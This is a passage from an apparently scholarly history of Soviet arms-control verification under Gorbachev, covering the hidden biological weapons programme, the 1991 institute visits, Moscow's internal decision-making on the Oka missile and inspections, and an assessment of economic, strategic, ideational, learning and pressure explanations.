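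Officials met twice in Zaikov's office in late July to draft a fuller answer. Shevardnadze's talking points of 1 August, translated as *Biological weapons*, contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons." They also include offers to allow visits to any facility the Americans had named and to let American scientists work there. The denial was a lie, and by 1990 Moscow had enough experience with inspections to offer them in support of it. Shevardnadze later hinted at the episode in his memoirs and added that lying is always unproductive.

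Gorbachev may have wanted to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) write in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that he tried to end it, but that the American and British governments never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded.

### The visits of January 1991

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The two sides had spent months agreeing on the sites, the length of each visit and the size of the team, and the Soviet hosts used that time to clean up the buildings and prepare cover stories.

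At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said sealed milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors couldn't examine documents, and they argued with their hosts over taking samples. They left more suspicious than when they arrived, but without conclusive proof.

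By then Moscow had asked for visits in return, although Gorbachev's original invitation had set no such condition. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, saw derelict equipment from before 1969, and claimed the United States had kept a capability in reserve. One of the team, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat. He later moved to the United States and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived their visitors.

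### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral inspections

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, ordered an end to the offensive programme and said publicly that it had violated the convention. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that experts could visit any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. They left military sites for later talks.

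In the first exercise under the agreement, a Russian commission visited the Leningrad institute in November 1992 to investigate it. Kelly recalls that the American and British observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

Western teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk again. The other three showed signs of work since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But each side could visit only four sites, and Russian officials defined a site by its legal owner. Other organisations of concern shared the grounds at Berdsk and Omutninsk, so the visitors could see them only by giving up one of their other visits.

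The return visits caused trouble in the United States. Russian experts asked to see two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, which agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. One site had been an anthrax plant in the Second World War and was now a ruin. In 1987 American officials had worried about Soviet inspectors on private property, and Pfizer's reaction suggests they had reason to. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to Washington's 2001 rejection of a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

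The process stalled over the military institutes. Biopreparat was peripheral to the programme. Russia did not open the army's laboratories or give a full account of their work. Talks continued until 1995, and in April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote a letter that the American secretary of state never answered. After Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials again said that the programme had been purely defensive.

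### Why only one of them opened

| Programme | Legal in the late 1980s? | What outsiders knew | Moscow's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chemical weapons | Yes | That a stockpile existed, but not its size | Admitted it in 1987, then declared it in stages |
| New nerve agents | Yes | Suspicions | Denied them and continued the work |
| Biological weapons | No | Suspicions, then Pasechnik's account from late 1989 | Denied them until 1992 |

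Legality explains much of why the Soviet Union opened its chemical weapons to view but kept its biological weapons secret. Gorbachev lost very little when he contradicted years of official denials in April 1987, because owning chemical weapons broke no treaty and few foreign governments can have believed the denials. Yazov's objection of January 1990 shows that the biological case looked different from inside. Any exchange of information would have exposed earlier statements as false, and those statements had denied a treaty violation. According to Shevardnadze's talking points, the state's "credibility and prestige" were at issue.

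But Foliant was legal, and Moscow hid it too. Outsiders did not know about the new agents, so nothing forced Moscow to disclose them, and they were probably worth more to the army than the bombs at Shikhany. The Australian ambassador to the Geneva talks thought Moscow was giving up its chemical weapons largely because they were becoming obsolete. If he was right, the opening was a sensible way to dispose of old stock while keeping the replacement. But that would not explain why Moscow also accepted challenge inspections, which could have reached the laboratories behind Foliant once a treaty was in force.

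Outside knowledge does not fully explain the difference either. After Pasechnik defected, Soviet leaders knew that London and Washington had a detailed account of the biological weapons program, yet they went on lying about it for two years. In the same month he defected, they admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated a treaty. Satellites had photographed the radar, and anyone could check its position on a map. A fermenter, however, can make either vaccine or anthrax, so a visitor who suspects it is making anthrax still has to prove it.

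The Soviet Union also faced few consequences from Western governments for lying about biological weapons. Those governments had held up a major treaty over the radar and complained about it in public for six years. They raised Pasechnik's evidence quietly, and Bush did not mention it when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. Kelly writes that the politics of those years tended to soften the pressure, since both governments wanted other things from Moscow, including agreement on Germany's future. It is uncertain whether harder pressure would have produced an admission, and it might have weakened Gorbachev against the people hiding the programme. Any general explanation of Soviet openness has to allow for that possibility.

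Yeltsin could admit the violation more easily because he could blame a government that no longer existed. The institutes' leaders could not shift the blame this way, and many of the senior directors were still in their posts a decade later.

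## Who decided in Moscow and how resistance was overcome

Several of the officials who hid the biological weapons programme also approved offers to open missile bases and chemical weapons plants. They did both through the same commission, where ministries settled their arms control positions before the Politburo saw them. Gorbachev usually worked through this commission, but on some of the most important questions he overruled or excluded the military.

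### How the agencies agreed on a position

Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in Soviet arms control decision-making until the Soviet Union dissolved, describe two levels of it in *The Big Five* (1995). The Big Five was a Politburo commission that supervised the negotiations and dated from 1969, the year the SALT talks began. Its working body was an interagency group known as "the Five" or, to some later writers, the Little Five.

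The signatures on a 17 February 1988 memorandum to Gorbachev give a good idea of who mattered by then. Zaikov, who chaired the commission, was the party secretary for the arms industry. Chebrikov headed the KGB, Shevardnadze the Foreign Ministry and Yazov the Defence Ministry. The fifth signatory, Dobrynin, had left the Washington embassy in May 1986 to run the International Department of the party's Central Committee, according to the US State Department.

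Savranskaya and Blanton use the agenda in Katayev's papers to describe a meeting that Zaikov chaired on 16 October 1987, which was entirely about the missile treaty. Akhromeyev presented two questions: whether to tell the Americans the real range of one missile, and what data to give them on the missiles the treaty covered. Staff had attached the technical facts and a recommended answer. An objection from one ministry could stop another's proposal at this stage. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry withdrew its draft on the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak the day after Yazov objected to it.

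The Politburo then approved the negotiators' instructions, which was still the rule when Yuri Nazarkin took over the Soviet delegation to the START talks in April 1989. But delegations evidently helped to write their own instructions. In his memoirs, Nazarkin recalls asking Moscow for instructions on a joint statement about future talks and being told that he had to send a possible text first. His American counterpart, Richard Burt, had much the same problem, so the two men worked out the statement on Sunday walks in the Jura mountains near Geneva.

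Military officers took part throughout. More than half of Nazarkin's delegation came from the military, and officers ranking from colonel to marshal often led the working groups on heavy bombers. Detinov, a lieutenant-general, was one of the two main Soviet representatives in the group on missile defence and space.

### The General Staff's advantage

The commission's members did not have equal influence. Before Gorbachev, the Defence Ministry and the General Staff set military doctrine and weapons requirements almost alone, and to a considerable degree they set arms control positions too (Lambeth 1990, *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?*). Katayev told American interviewers that the defence minister and the party secretaries for defence and the arms industry had decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice.

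The military also controlled the information. At a conference whose transcript the National Security Archive published, a former Soviet Foreign Ministry official said that his ministry "really knew very little" about military thinking. Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister who sat in the Five, knew a little more than his colleagues, but not everything. Diplomats who did not know what a base contained were poorly placed to argue that foreigners could safely inspect it.

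This began to change after 1985, although the commission survived. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) reports that Gorbachev gave civilian advisers a bigger role and created a new arms control section in the International Department. He put a senior military expert in charge of it, so the party leadership could check the General Staff's advice with someone who understood the weapons. Shevardnadze's ministry and civilian researchers at the Academy of Sciences also pressed for more influence. They succeeded only in part, and as late as August 1990 Lambeth saw no sign that civilians had joined officers in working out the technical details of defence policy.

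*The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024), a study by the American research organisation CNA, treats the two Soviet committees as a useful example of a fully engaged process and finds nothing comparable for arms control in Russia today. It also concludes that senior officers have to take part if the leadership wants to resolve its concerns and get the bureaucracy moving. The Soviet record mostly supports this. For example, leaving senior officers out led to trouble over the Oka missile.

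### The new appointments

Gorbachev gradually replaced many of the people around him. Shevardnadze succeeded Gromyko as foreign minister in July 1985. Gromyko, who had mocked inspection at the opening of the Stockholm talks, moved to the largely ceremonial post of head of state. Chernyaev became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant early in 1986. Yakovlev rose through the party secretariat, where he oversaw public diplomacy, and became a full member of the Politburo in June 1987.

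The military leadership changed more slowly. At his first Central Committee meeting as leader, Gorbachev kept Defence Minister Sokolov as only a candidate member of the Politburo, although the two previous ministers had been full members. That July he reportedly told senior commanders in Minsk that the party ran the military, not the other way round. But he left Sokolov in office for another two years.

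On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small Cessna across hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed beside Red Square. The embarrassment gave Gorbachev a reason to dismiss Sokolov, the defence minister, and the head of the air defences within days. Sokolov's replacement, Yazov, owed his promotion to Gorbachev. The CIA thought the dismissals had probably cowed most senior officers, while some younger ones may have welcomed the vacancies.

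### A disarmament plan from the General Staff

The January 1986 programme to abolish nuclear weapons originated in the military rather than being forced on it by civilian reformers. Akhromeyev's officers began drafting it in secret, and he told Kornienko about it in the spring of 1985. They had a text by the middle of the summer but waited for a moment when both Gorbachev and the Americans might be receptive. The Geneva summit in November seemed to provide one, because Reagan had turned out to want abolition too. At the end of December Akhromeyev showed the plan to Sokolov, and Kornienko took it to Shevardnadze. General Nikolai Chervov carried it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea.

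The General Staff had military reasons for proposing to abolish nuclear weapons. Soviet war plans assumed that troops could advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. Internal studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Without nuclear weapons, the Warsaw Pact might benefit from its larger conventional forces, and NATO would lose the Pershing II missiles that Soviet leaders feared most. According to General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, Akhromeyev reasoned that if the Americans happened to accept, the Soviet side could make full use of that conventional advantage.

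Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, writes that the programme's drafters put the chances of the Americans accepting it close to zero and wanted a strong negotiating position and some good propaganda. Dobrynin admitted that it contained propaganda. Chernyaev was impressed at first, writing in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to "end the arms race at all costs", but he later came to see the plan as mainly a propaganda exercise by the military. So some of Gorbachev's reformers came to distrust the programme because it came from the General Staff.

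Gorbachev took Akhromeyev and Kornienko's plan more seriously than they had. Grachev argues that by adopting it, Gorbachev was able to "trap" the military into supporting very deep cuts. The argument can be extended to inspection, because the plan as published also offered on-site inspection, and officers who had sponsored the plan could hardly reject inspection outright. Savranskaya and Blanton do not say who wrote the inspection clause, so the General Staff may have had less to do with that part.

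If the programme was a trap, it still left the military plenty of room to resist. It had made it harder to refuse inspection in general, but each particular inspection still had to be argued over. That June, Akhromeyev still opposed the inspection of military exercises, and he was able to make his case before Gorbachev overruled him.

### The Oka decision

The Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, was a new mobile missile that the army was proud of. Soviet engineers had tested it to a range of 400 kilometres, below the planned treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, so by the Soviet figures the treaty would not cover it. Shultz wanted it included anyway, and said the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe.

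Shevardnadze agreed to the concession in principle on 13 April 1987, and Gorbachev confirmed it when he met Shultz the next day. Sokolov and Akhromeyev were both on record against it, and neither had approved it. Gorbachev reported on the talks to the Politburo on 16 April but, according to the National Security Archive, did not mention the concession. He did not announce the decision to the Politburo until 9 July.

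The participants' memoirs disagree about Akhromeyev's part in this:

| Account | What it says about 14 April |
|---|---|
| Shevardnadze's memoirs | Akhromeyev sat next to Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles, and the decision needed military consent |
| Akhromeyev and Kornienko's memoirs | Gorbachev and Shevardnadze deliberately left Akhromeyev out until they had made the concession, and did not tell him about it |
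| Transcripts | Only Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Dobrynin attended for the Soviet side at first; after Akhromeyev arrived, nobody mentioned shorter-range missiles |

The transcripts confirm Akhromeyev's account of his attendance. They don't show why nobody had invited him earlier, and for that we depend on his and Kornienko's word. His absence was certainly odd, because he had led the Soviet experts in the military working group at Reykjavik six months before, as the Soviet record of the group's talks confirms (*Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986*). The newspapers on the day after his absence made matters worse by giving the impression that he had been present throughout and must have agreed.

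Sokolov called the decision a "state crime" in the Central Committee's building. Rust landed a few weeks later, and Sokolov lost his job. The military kept trying to reopen the question through the summer and autumn. According to Akhromeyev, the leadership threatened party disciplinary measures against officers who had worked on the negotiations and criticised the concession at party meetings. Since almost every senior officer belonged to the party, this threatened their careers.

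Kornienko recalled that persuading the military leaders took six months of pressure, and that some never signed. Akhromeyev dates the formal internal decision to about a week before the Washington summit in December. If he is right, Soviet diplomats negotiated for more than seven months on the basis of a concession that their own agencies had not formally accepted.

The military's case was weaker than the memoirs suggest. The papers for Zaikov's meeting of 16 October listed the Oka's actual range as up to 600 kilometres, in a modification called the Oka-U. That was within the range the treaty covered, so Shultz had a better reason to insist than the Soviet figures implied. The staff recommended hiding the real range from the Americans and continuing to call the Oka a 400-kilometre missile. They also suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range to 400 kilometres, which would have covered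 a planned American missile, the Lance-2, as well, but the minimum stayed at 500. Akhromeyev presented this item, so by then he presumably knew that the range printed in Soviet documents was too low.

This happened while the two sides were finishing the most intrusive inspection rules either had ever accepted. At the same meeting, Akhromeyev presented the data on Soviet missiles that inspectors would later check. Soviet officials still wanted to hide things from inspectors even as they agreed to let them in.

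The anger continued after the treaty was signed. On 29 December 1987, three weeks later, party members in the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department met to air their complaints. The memorandum of February 1988 described the meeting to Gorbachev in fairly positive terms, but it acknowledged large Soviet concessions and poor communication between the ministries. The Soviet Union later destroyed all 239 of its Okas.

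### Why the resistance stayed limited

Officers complained about inspection as well as missiles. The CIA listed verification measures, along with the test moratorium and troop cuts, among the proposals that had caused tension with the military, but it did not expect this tension to become a serious political problem for Gorbachev. The party controlled the armed forces effectively, and officers had a strong tradition of obeying it. Officers were also divided, and some expected investment in advanced industry to give them better weapons later. In the meantime, arms factories could already produce most of what the military had expected to receive up to 1989.

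The CIA saw more danger in the Politburo, where most members were still independent of Gorbachev. It named Gromyko among those who reportedly thought Gorbachev was too optimistic about restraining American military programmes through arms control, but admitted that its evidence on Soviet debates was mostly second-hand. If Gromyko had these doubts, they had not stopped him from formally proposing the separate missile talks that Gorbachev wanted.

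### Did new people change the policy?

If Gorbachev obtained inspections by removing their opponents, the main concessions should have come after he had replaced those opponents. The dates only partly fit:

| Soviet step | Foreign minister | Defence minister | Head of the General Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1984: permanent watch on the destruction of chemical weapons | Gromyko | Ustinov | Ogarkov |
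| January 1986: on-site inspection in principle | Shevardnadze | Sokolov | Akhromeyev |
| August 1986: inspection of military exercises | Shevardnadze | Sokolov | Akhromeyev |
| April 1987: most of the American inspection measures in the draft missile treaty | Shevardnadze | Sokolov | Akhromeyev |
| August 1987: challenge inspection of chemical weapons sites, with no right of refusal | Shevardnadze | Yazov | Akhromeyev |

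Sokolov's dismissal came too late to explain most of this, and he had signed the memo that let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. Akhromeyev had headed the General Staff, and Chebrikov the KGB, since before Gorbachev took power. Dismissing Sokolov probably mattered more for the decision on the Oka missile, and for getting the generals to accept the finished treaty, than for the principle of inspection.

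Shevardnadze's replacement of Gromyko as foreign minister fits the dates better. Shevardnadze had no past refusals of inspection to defend, and he supported Grinevsky against the military in the Stockholm talks. But Soviet negotiators made their first offer on chemical weapons while Gromyko was still foreign minister, so his departure can't be the whole explanation either.

Gorbachev's own appointment probably mattered most. The concessions required a General Secretary who would overrule the head of the General Staff, as at Stockholm, or act without him, as on the Oka. Lambeth similarly writes that the civilian experts' influence depended on Gorbachev personally and had not yet become part of the system.

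The men Gorbachev appointed did not always favour openness either. Yazov, whom he chose as defence minister, opposed any disclosure about Sverdlovsk, whereas Akhromeyev, whom he had inherited, had gone to Stockholm to confirm that Moscow would accept inspectors.

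## Five explanations tested against the cases

Gorbachev could overrule his generals, but that doesn't explain why he wanted foreign inspectors. Scholars have given five main explanations: the Soviet economy was failing, secrecy had lost much of its value, new ideas about security had reached the leadership, the leaders had learned from experience, or American pressure had forced the change. Most of them were trying to explain the end of the Cold War as a whole, so their arguments need some adapting before we can test them against the inspection cases.

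### The cases compared

| Case | What Moscow opened | What outsiders already knew | Who resisted | What Moscow got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations, July 1986 | Ground 200 km from its main test site | When it tested, and roughly how large the explosions were | The military | Publicity for its test moratorium |
| Stockholm agreement, September 1986 | Exercises in the field | Large troop movements, from satellites | Akhromeyev and the KGB | A second conference, on disarmament, and the right to inspect NATO exercises |
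| Krasnoyarsk, September 1987 | An unfinished radar | Its position, size and direction | Later critics, apparently in the military | Publicity |
| Chemical weapons, 1987 | Older munitions and, under a future treaty, any suspect site | That a stockpile existed | No open opposition, but officials hid the newer agents | Progress in the treaty talks and a visit to an American depot |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Declared missile sites and one factory gate | Where the bases were, but not how many missiles they held | The military, mainly over the Oka | The removal of American missiles from Europe |
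| Test site, September 1988 | A nuclear explosion at close range | The size of explosions, within a wide margin | Experts who doubted the American method | A way to bring the test treaties of 1974 and 1976 into force |
| Biological institutes, January 1991 | Four institutes, cleaned up beforehand | Suspicions, then Pasechnik's account | Yazov and the programme's managers | Time, and a return visit |

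Seven cases involving the same few officials can't settle what caused the change, especially since each visit made the next one easier to arrange. They are more useful for ruling out explanations. The biological institutes are the hardest test, because Moscow kept lying about them while it was opening almost everything else.

### Economic pressure

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material pressures drove the change in Soviet foreign policy. The Soviet Union was falling behind its rivals, and Western companies were spreading production across borders, which a closed economy could not take part in. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that new ideas played a part but think they largely reflected these pressures. They pay particular attention to hard-line officials, who felt the economic pressure but resisted the new ideas. If even these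 officials came to accept a smaller military and a cheaper empire, the new ideas were probably not the main cause of the change.

The Soviet Union was under real economic pressure. In 1978 the CIA estimated Soviet military spending at 11 to 13 percent of national output, and in the late 1980s independent scholars estimated it at 15 to 17 percent. *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri, 2002) reports that growth had been slowing since the 1970s and that basic foods were short in parts of the country. Then in 1986 the average price of oil, the country's main source of hard currency, fell from about $27 a barrel to about $14.

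English objected in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth had favoured material causes and neglected the reformers. They disagreed partly over whether Soviet hardliners had any real alternative to retrenchment, a question Brooks and Wohlforth addressed in their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*.

This debate mostly overlooks that wanting fewer weapons and admitting inspectors are separate decisions. Inspection saved the Soviet government no money, because it had to pay for escorts at home and for its own inspectors abroad. If it had wanted only savings, it could have cut its forces unilaterally, as Gorbachev did in December 1988 when he announced a reduction of 500,000 troops that required no inspections.

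Economic pressure could still lead to inspection indirectly. Gorbachev wanted the Americans to stop competing too, which required agreements, and Washington would not sign agreements without inspectors. Before Reykjavik he warned that a new arms race would be "beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it", according to historian Vladislav Zubok's Boston Review essay on Gorbachev. On this reading, he accepted inspection to get the arms cuts.

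That explanation fits the INF Treaty well but not the seismic stations or the Krasnoyarsk visit, neither of which was part of an agreement to cut anything. It partly fits the Stockholm agreement, which removed no weapons but opened the way to talks on conventional forces, where the possible savings were larger.

The timing also fits the economic explanation poorly. Gorbachev offered inspection in January 1986, before most of the fall in the oil price. That October he told the Politburo not to touch the defence budget, although he may only have been reassuring the military. The clearest evidence of economic motives dates from 1988 and after. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article on the START talks in the Texas National Security Review, reports that in February 1988 Gorbachev conceded that his domestic reforms could not succeed "without a significant reduction in military spending". By the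 summer of 1991, when American inspectors had already been living at Votkinsk for three years, he was hurrying to finish START before a meeting of the G-7, the group of leading industrial democracies, because he hoped for a large aid package.

Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly answer that they are describing a long decline, not one bad year. But Moscow needed Western money most in 1990 and 1991, when it was also lying to Western governments about its biological weapons. A government asking for aid has a good reason not to confess to breaking a treaty, so the lying does not refute the economic explanation, but it does suggest that economic need could lead to concealment as easily as to openness.

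### The falling value of secrecy

In the 1950s, secrecy helped protect a weak Soviet Union from attack. By the 1980s, American satellites regularly photographed its bases, and Moscow had enough missiles to retaliate against any attacker. Perhaps it accepted inspectors because it had less to lose by admitting them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the most precise version of this idea, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection is acceptable only if it reveals enough to deter cheating but not enough to help the other side attack. If the least inspection that would deter cheating reveals too much, the two sides can't reach an agreement, however much both would gain from one.

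In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. An agreement that the watched state would keep is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. It depends on the chance λ that secret arming succeeds in a given period, on what the state would get once armed (W) compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed (V), and on the cost of arming (k). On the left-hand side, S is the two states' combined gain from avoiding an arms race or a war. A state that cheats loses its share of that gain if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and the other state detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ makes future gains count slightly less than present ones.

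As an invented example, suppose the two states are dividing something worth 10 and each expects 4.5 without a deal, so S is 1. A newly armed state would get 8. Arming costs 0.09 and has a one in five chance of success, and δ is 0.9. The temptation to cheat is then 0.54, and the inequality holds only if monitoring catches at least half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded.

Too much openness can also make an agreement fail. In the same example, the watched state could expel the inspectors and start arming, which would be worth 5.1 to it (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4.5, less 0.1 for the cost). An agreement must give it at least that much, which leaves the watching state no more than 4.9. If the inspectors' reports would make an attack worth more than 4.9 to the watching state, it does better by attacking. The old Soviet argument that inspection before disarmament is espionage concerned this upper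 limit on openness.

Coe and Vaynman find similar fears in quite different governments. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection partly because it would expose low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces because he believed the Americans would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

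One explanation is that the Soviet Union accepted inspections mostly because its political leaders revised their estimate of the risk. They decided that their officers were protecting incompetence more than military power, and that inspectors would embarrass the armed forces without changing the military balance. Akhromeyev's own objection to inspections tends to support this view. In the summer of 1986 he told the Politburo that inspectors would see the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe, "all that shame". Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that the opposition to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

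So secrecy could be very valuable to the officers in charge while doing little for the country. A leader who suspected his military of misleading him might even have welcomed foreign inspectors, because he would also learn from what they found.

One objection is that satellites and rough parity both existed in the 1970s, when Moscow still refused inspections. Coe and Vaynman can partly answer this. Satellites could check the silos and submarines that SALT limited, so neither government needed inspectors, but they could not adequately check mobile missiles like the SS-20. This explains why an agreement on those missiles needed inspectors, but not why Moscow became willing to admit them.

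Better sensors don't always make secrets less valuable, either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology can improve monitoring and still make an agreement harder to reach if it also improves espionage. The Soviet officials at Votkinsk who objected to storing X-ray images on tape had much the same worry.

Parity also reassured Soviet planners less than one might expect. American analysts estimated that as many as 650 Soviet long-range land-based missiles would survive an American first strike, but according to *Negotiating Primacy*, by 1979 the Soviet Union had hardened its silos only enough for about 300 to survive. This makes the Soviet refusals of inspections in the 1970s easier to understand. But the new American missiles of the 1980s were more accurate, so on purely military grounds Soviet secrets should have become more valuable under Gorbachev.

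START shows that Moscow sometimes accepted openness that weakened it militarily. Soviet engineers had put some long-range missiles on mobile launchers so that they could survive an attack. American officials admitted privately that they had "no ability to effectively target" them. Washington first wanted to ban these missiles, then agreed to allow them under strict rules. Moscow proposed keeping them day to day in areas of 100 square kilometres, and Washington proposed 25. The final treaty limited each area to 5 square kilometres and ten missiles, and required the owner to give notice before dispersing them more widely. These rules made the missiles easier to count, but also easier to track and attack.

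Gorbachev accepted risks like these because he didn't think they mattered much. He told the Politburo in May 1987 that no enemy would attack, since the retaliation would be unacceptable, and that a country that insisted on matching every rifle could forget about building socialism. Someone who believes this has little reason to fear what an inspector might learn at a missile base. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Gorbachev thought the Americans had almost nothing to gain by attacking a more open Soviet Union. The trade-off therefore describes his choice well, but that choice depended in large part on his change of mind, which the model does not explain.

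### New thinking and the people who carried it

Brooks and Wohlforth summarise the work of scholars who tried to explain where the new beliefs came from, though they disagree with them. Jeffrey Checkel argues in *Ideas and International Political Change* that a crisis discredits old policies and gives specialists with new ideas a chance to reach the leaders. Thomas Risse-Kappen and Matthew Evangelista put more weight on the contacts through which scientists and arms control experts passed ideas between countries. Their argument fits the Soviet Union fairly well, because its centralised system made it hard for unofficial ideas to reach the top, but if the leader accepted one, few people could stop him from acting on it.

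The ideas were older than Gorbachev's time in power. Zubok writes in Boston Review that well-placed analysts in Moscow were already discussing "new thinking" in 1982 and 1983. The Soviet leadership also set up a committee under the physicist Roald Sagdeyev to manage contacts with Western opponents of nuclear weapons. After the Geneva summit of November 1985, Gorbachev brought Sagdeyev, Velikhov and Georgi Arbatov into his inner group of advisers.

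New thinking also gives a reason to accept inspection that doesn't depend on how burdensome inspection is. If a country is safe only when its rival feels safe, it benefits from letting the rival inspect it. The old view of security as a contest made the rival's anxiety seem harmless, or even useful.

This explanation best fits the seismic stations, which the economic explanation fits worst. The stations saved no money, and the American government had not asked for them. They came from friendship between Soviet and American physicists and from Gorbachev's wish to win a public argument about testing. Evangelista credits the international disarmament movement with the initial idea of the Soviet test moratorium and especially with its continuation until February 1987, although the United States refused to join.

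Brooks and Wohlforth would ask why Soviet leaders accepted these ideas when they did. Soviet scientists had been meeting Western ones for decades, and leaders before Gorbachev had largely ignored the results. Part of the answer must be the crisis that made a new leader look for new ideas. The other part was Gorbachev himself, since someone else facing the same crisis might have listened to different advisers. No one can say with any confidence how much each contributed.

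The biological programme is a bigger problem for the scientific-network explanation. Soviet and American scientists were also meeting to discuss biological weapons, but these contacts did not open the programme. This may be because Velikhov could give the seismologists useful access without exposing a forbidden weapon, whereas any biologist who offered real access would have exposed a treaty violation. Scientific networks may therefore work much better for opening sites that would embarrass the host than sites that would incriminate it.

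### Learning or a change of tactics

Janice Gross Stein called Gorbachev an "uncommitted thinker and motivated learner" in the title of her study. He came to nuclear weapons policy late, with little commitment to the old doctrine, and he needed a calmer relationship with the West for his domestic reforms. On this view, he changed his mind gradually by trying things and seeing what happened.

Zubok's evidence supports much of this. Gorbachev had made his career in agriculture and took little interest in the technical side of missiles. During a simulated attack, he refused to order retaliation, saying, "I will not press the button even for training purposes." Foreign leaders also changed his view of the United States. In July 1986 President Mitterrand of France advised him not to treat American politics "as something set in stone", and Richard Nixon told him that Reagan no longer hoped to bring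 down the Soviet system by pressure.

Gorbachev's views on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, also changed. In March 1986 he asked the Politburo, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!" Yet at Reykjavik that October he gave up a likely agreement on medium-range missiles because Reagan would not restrict the programme. Four months later he stopped linking the two issues, and Savranskaya and Blanton believe he was less afraid of SDI by then. In September 1989 he stopped making START depend on new limits to space weapons. He seems to have learned, though slowly and unevenly, and Zubok himself takes the Reykjavik package as proof that this learning had strict limits.

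A leader who has only changed tactics can do most of the same things as one whose beliefs have changed. To tell them apart, we can ask whether he kept the policy when it brought no reward, whether he applied it where it put him at a disadvantage, and whether he talked the same way in private. The moratorium on nuclear tests meets the first condition, because it lasted eighteen months without an American response, although it did bring good publicity. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo about parity meet the third. Zubok makes a similar distinction between two phases, arguing that Gorbachev at first wanted disarmament as a way out of the deadlock with the West, and after Chernobyl came to see it as part of a reform of the whole international order.

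The evidence for learning is weaker on inspection itself. Gorbachev offered inspections in January 1986, before any American inspectors had visited, so he can't have learned from their visits that inspections were harmless. Experience mattered more afterwards. Boston Review treats the Stockholm inspections as essential preparation for carrying out the INF Treaty, and the seismologists' stay in Kazakhstan probably made it easier for the Soviets to receive American officials at the test site.

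Soviet officials' handling of the visits to the biological institutes showed that some of what they had learned had nothing to do with trust. They had learned how to manage an inspection, which was useful to people with something to hide. If learning means that the leaders had come to think openness was right, they should have been open about those institutes by 1991.

### American pressure

Supporters of Reagan's policy can point to a plan that seems to have worked. In January 1983 he approved a directive, NSDD 75, that called for military growth, an ideological offensive and negotiation from strength. Moscow would have to "take the first step". Two months later he announced SDI. According to Suri, Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his government treated the announcement as a real threat. A race in missile defence would have favoured the United States, which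 had better computers and more money.

The outcome of START makes the case stronger. *Negotiating Primacy* compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the treaty of 1991 on five disputed subjects. Washington won on three:

- The treaty did not link cuts in offensive weapons to new limits on missile defence.
- The Soviet Union had to halve its force of heavy missiles, from 308 to 154.
- Air-launched cruise missiles were legal under generous counting rules.

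The rules on sea-launched cruise missiles were a compromise that favoured the United States. Moscow won only the right to keep mobile missiles. Gorbachev knew the bargain was uneven and complained to Baker that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds".

But this pressure produced no such concessions at first. The Soviet side walked out of the strategic arms talks in December 1983, nine months after the SDI speech. Soviet designers had meanwhile begun to study countermeasures. They narrowed about 200 options to 30, which they calculated would cost a tenth as much as the American programme. Suri noted in 2002 that nobody had yet written a detailed study of the Soviet response to SDI, so there was little evidence for claims that it caused panic in Moscow.

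Gorbachev's concessions increased as his fear of SDI declined, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if fear had caused them. If SDI had forced him to the table, he should at least have tried to get limits on it in return for his concessions, and he did try, but failed. In 1987 Washington instead offered him information, including briefings, observation of some tests and visits to missile defence sites, but the offer did not forbid any activity. He eventually dropped his demand for limits.

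A second kind of pressure, American conditions on agreements, had a more direct effect. The Americans would not sign the Stockholm or INF agreements without inspection, and they refused to conclude START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. Gorbachev wanted these agreements, so he had to accept inspection and give up the radar. This also fits the difference between how the Soviets handled the radar, which held up a treaty, and the biological weapons, which did not.

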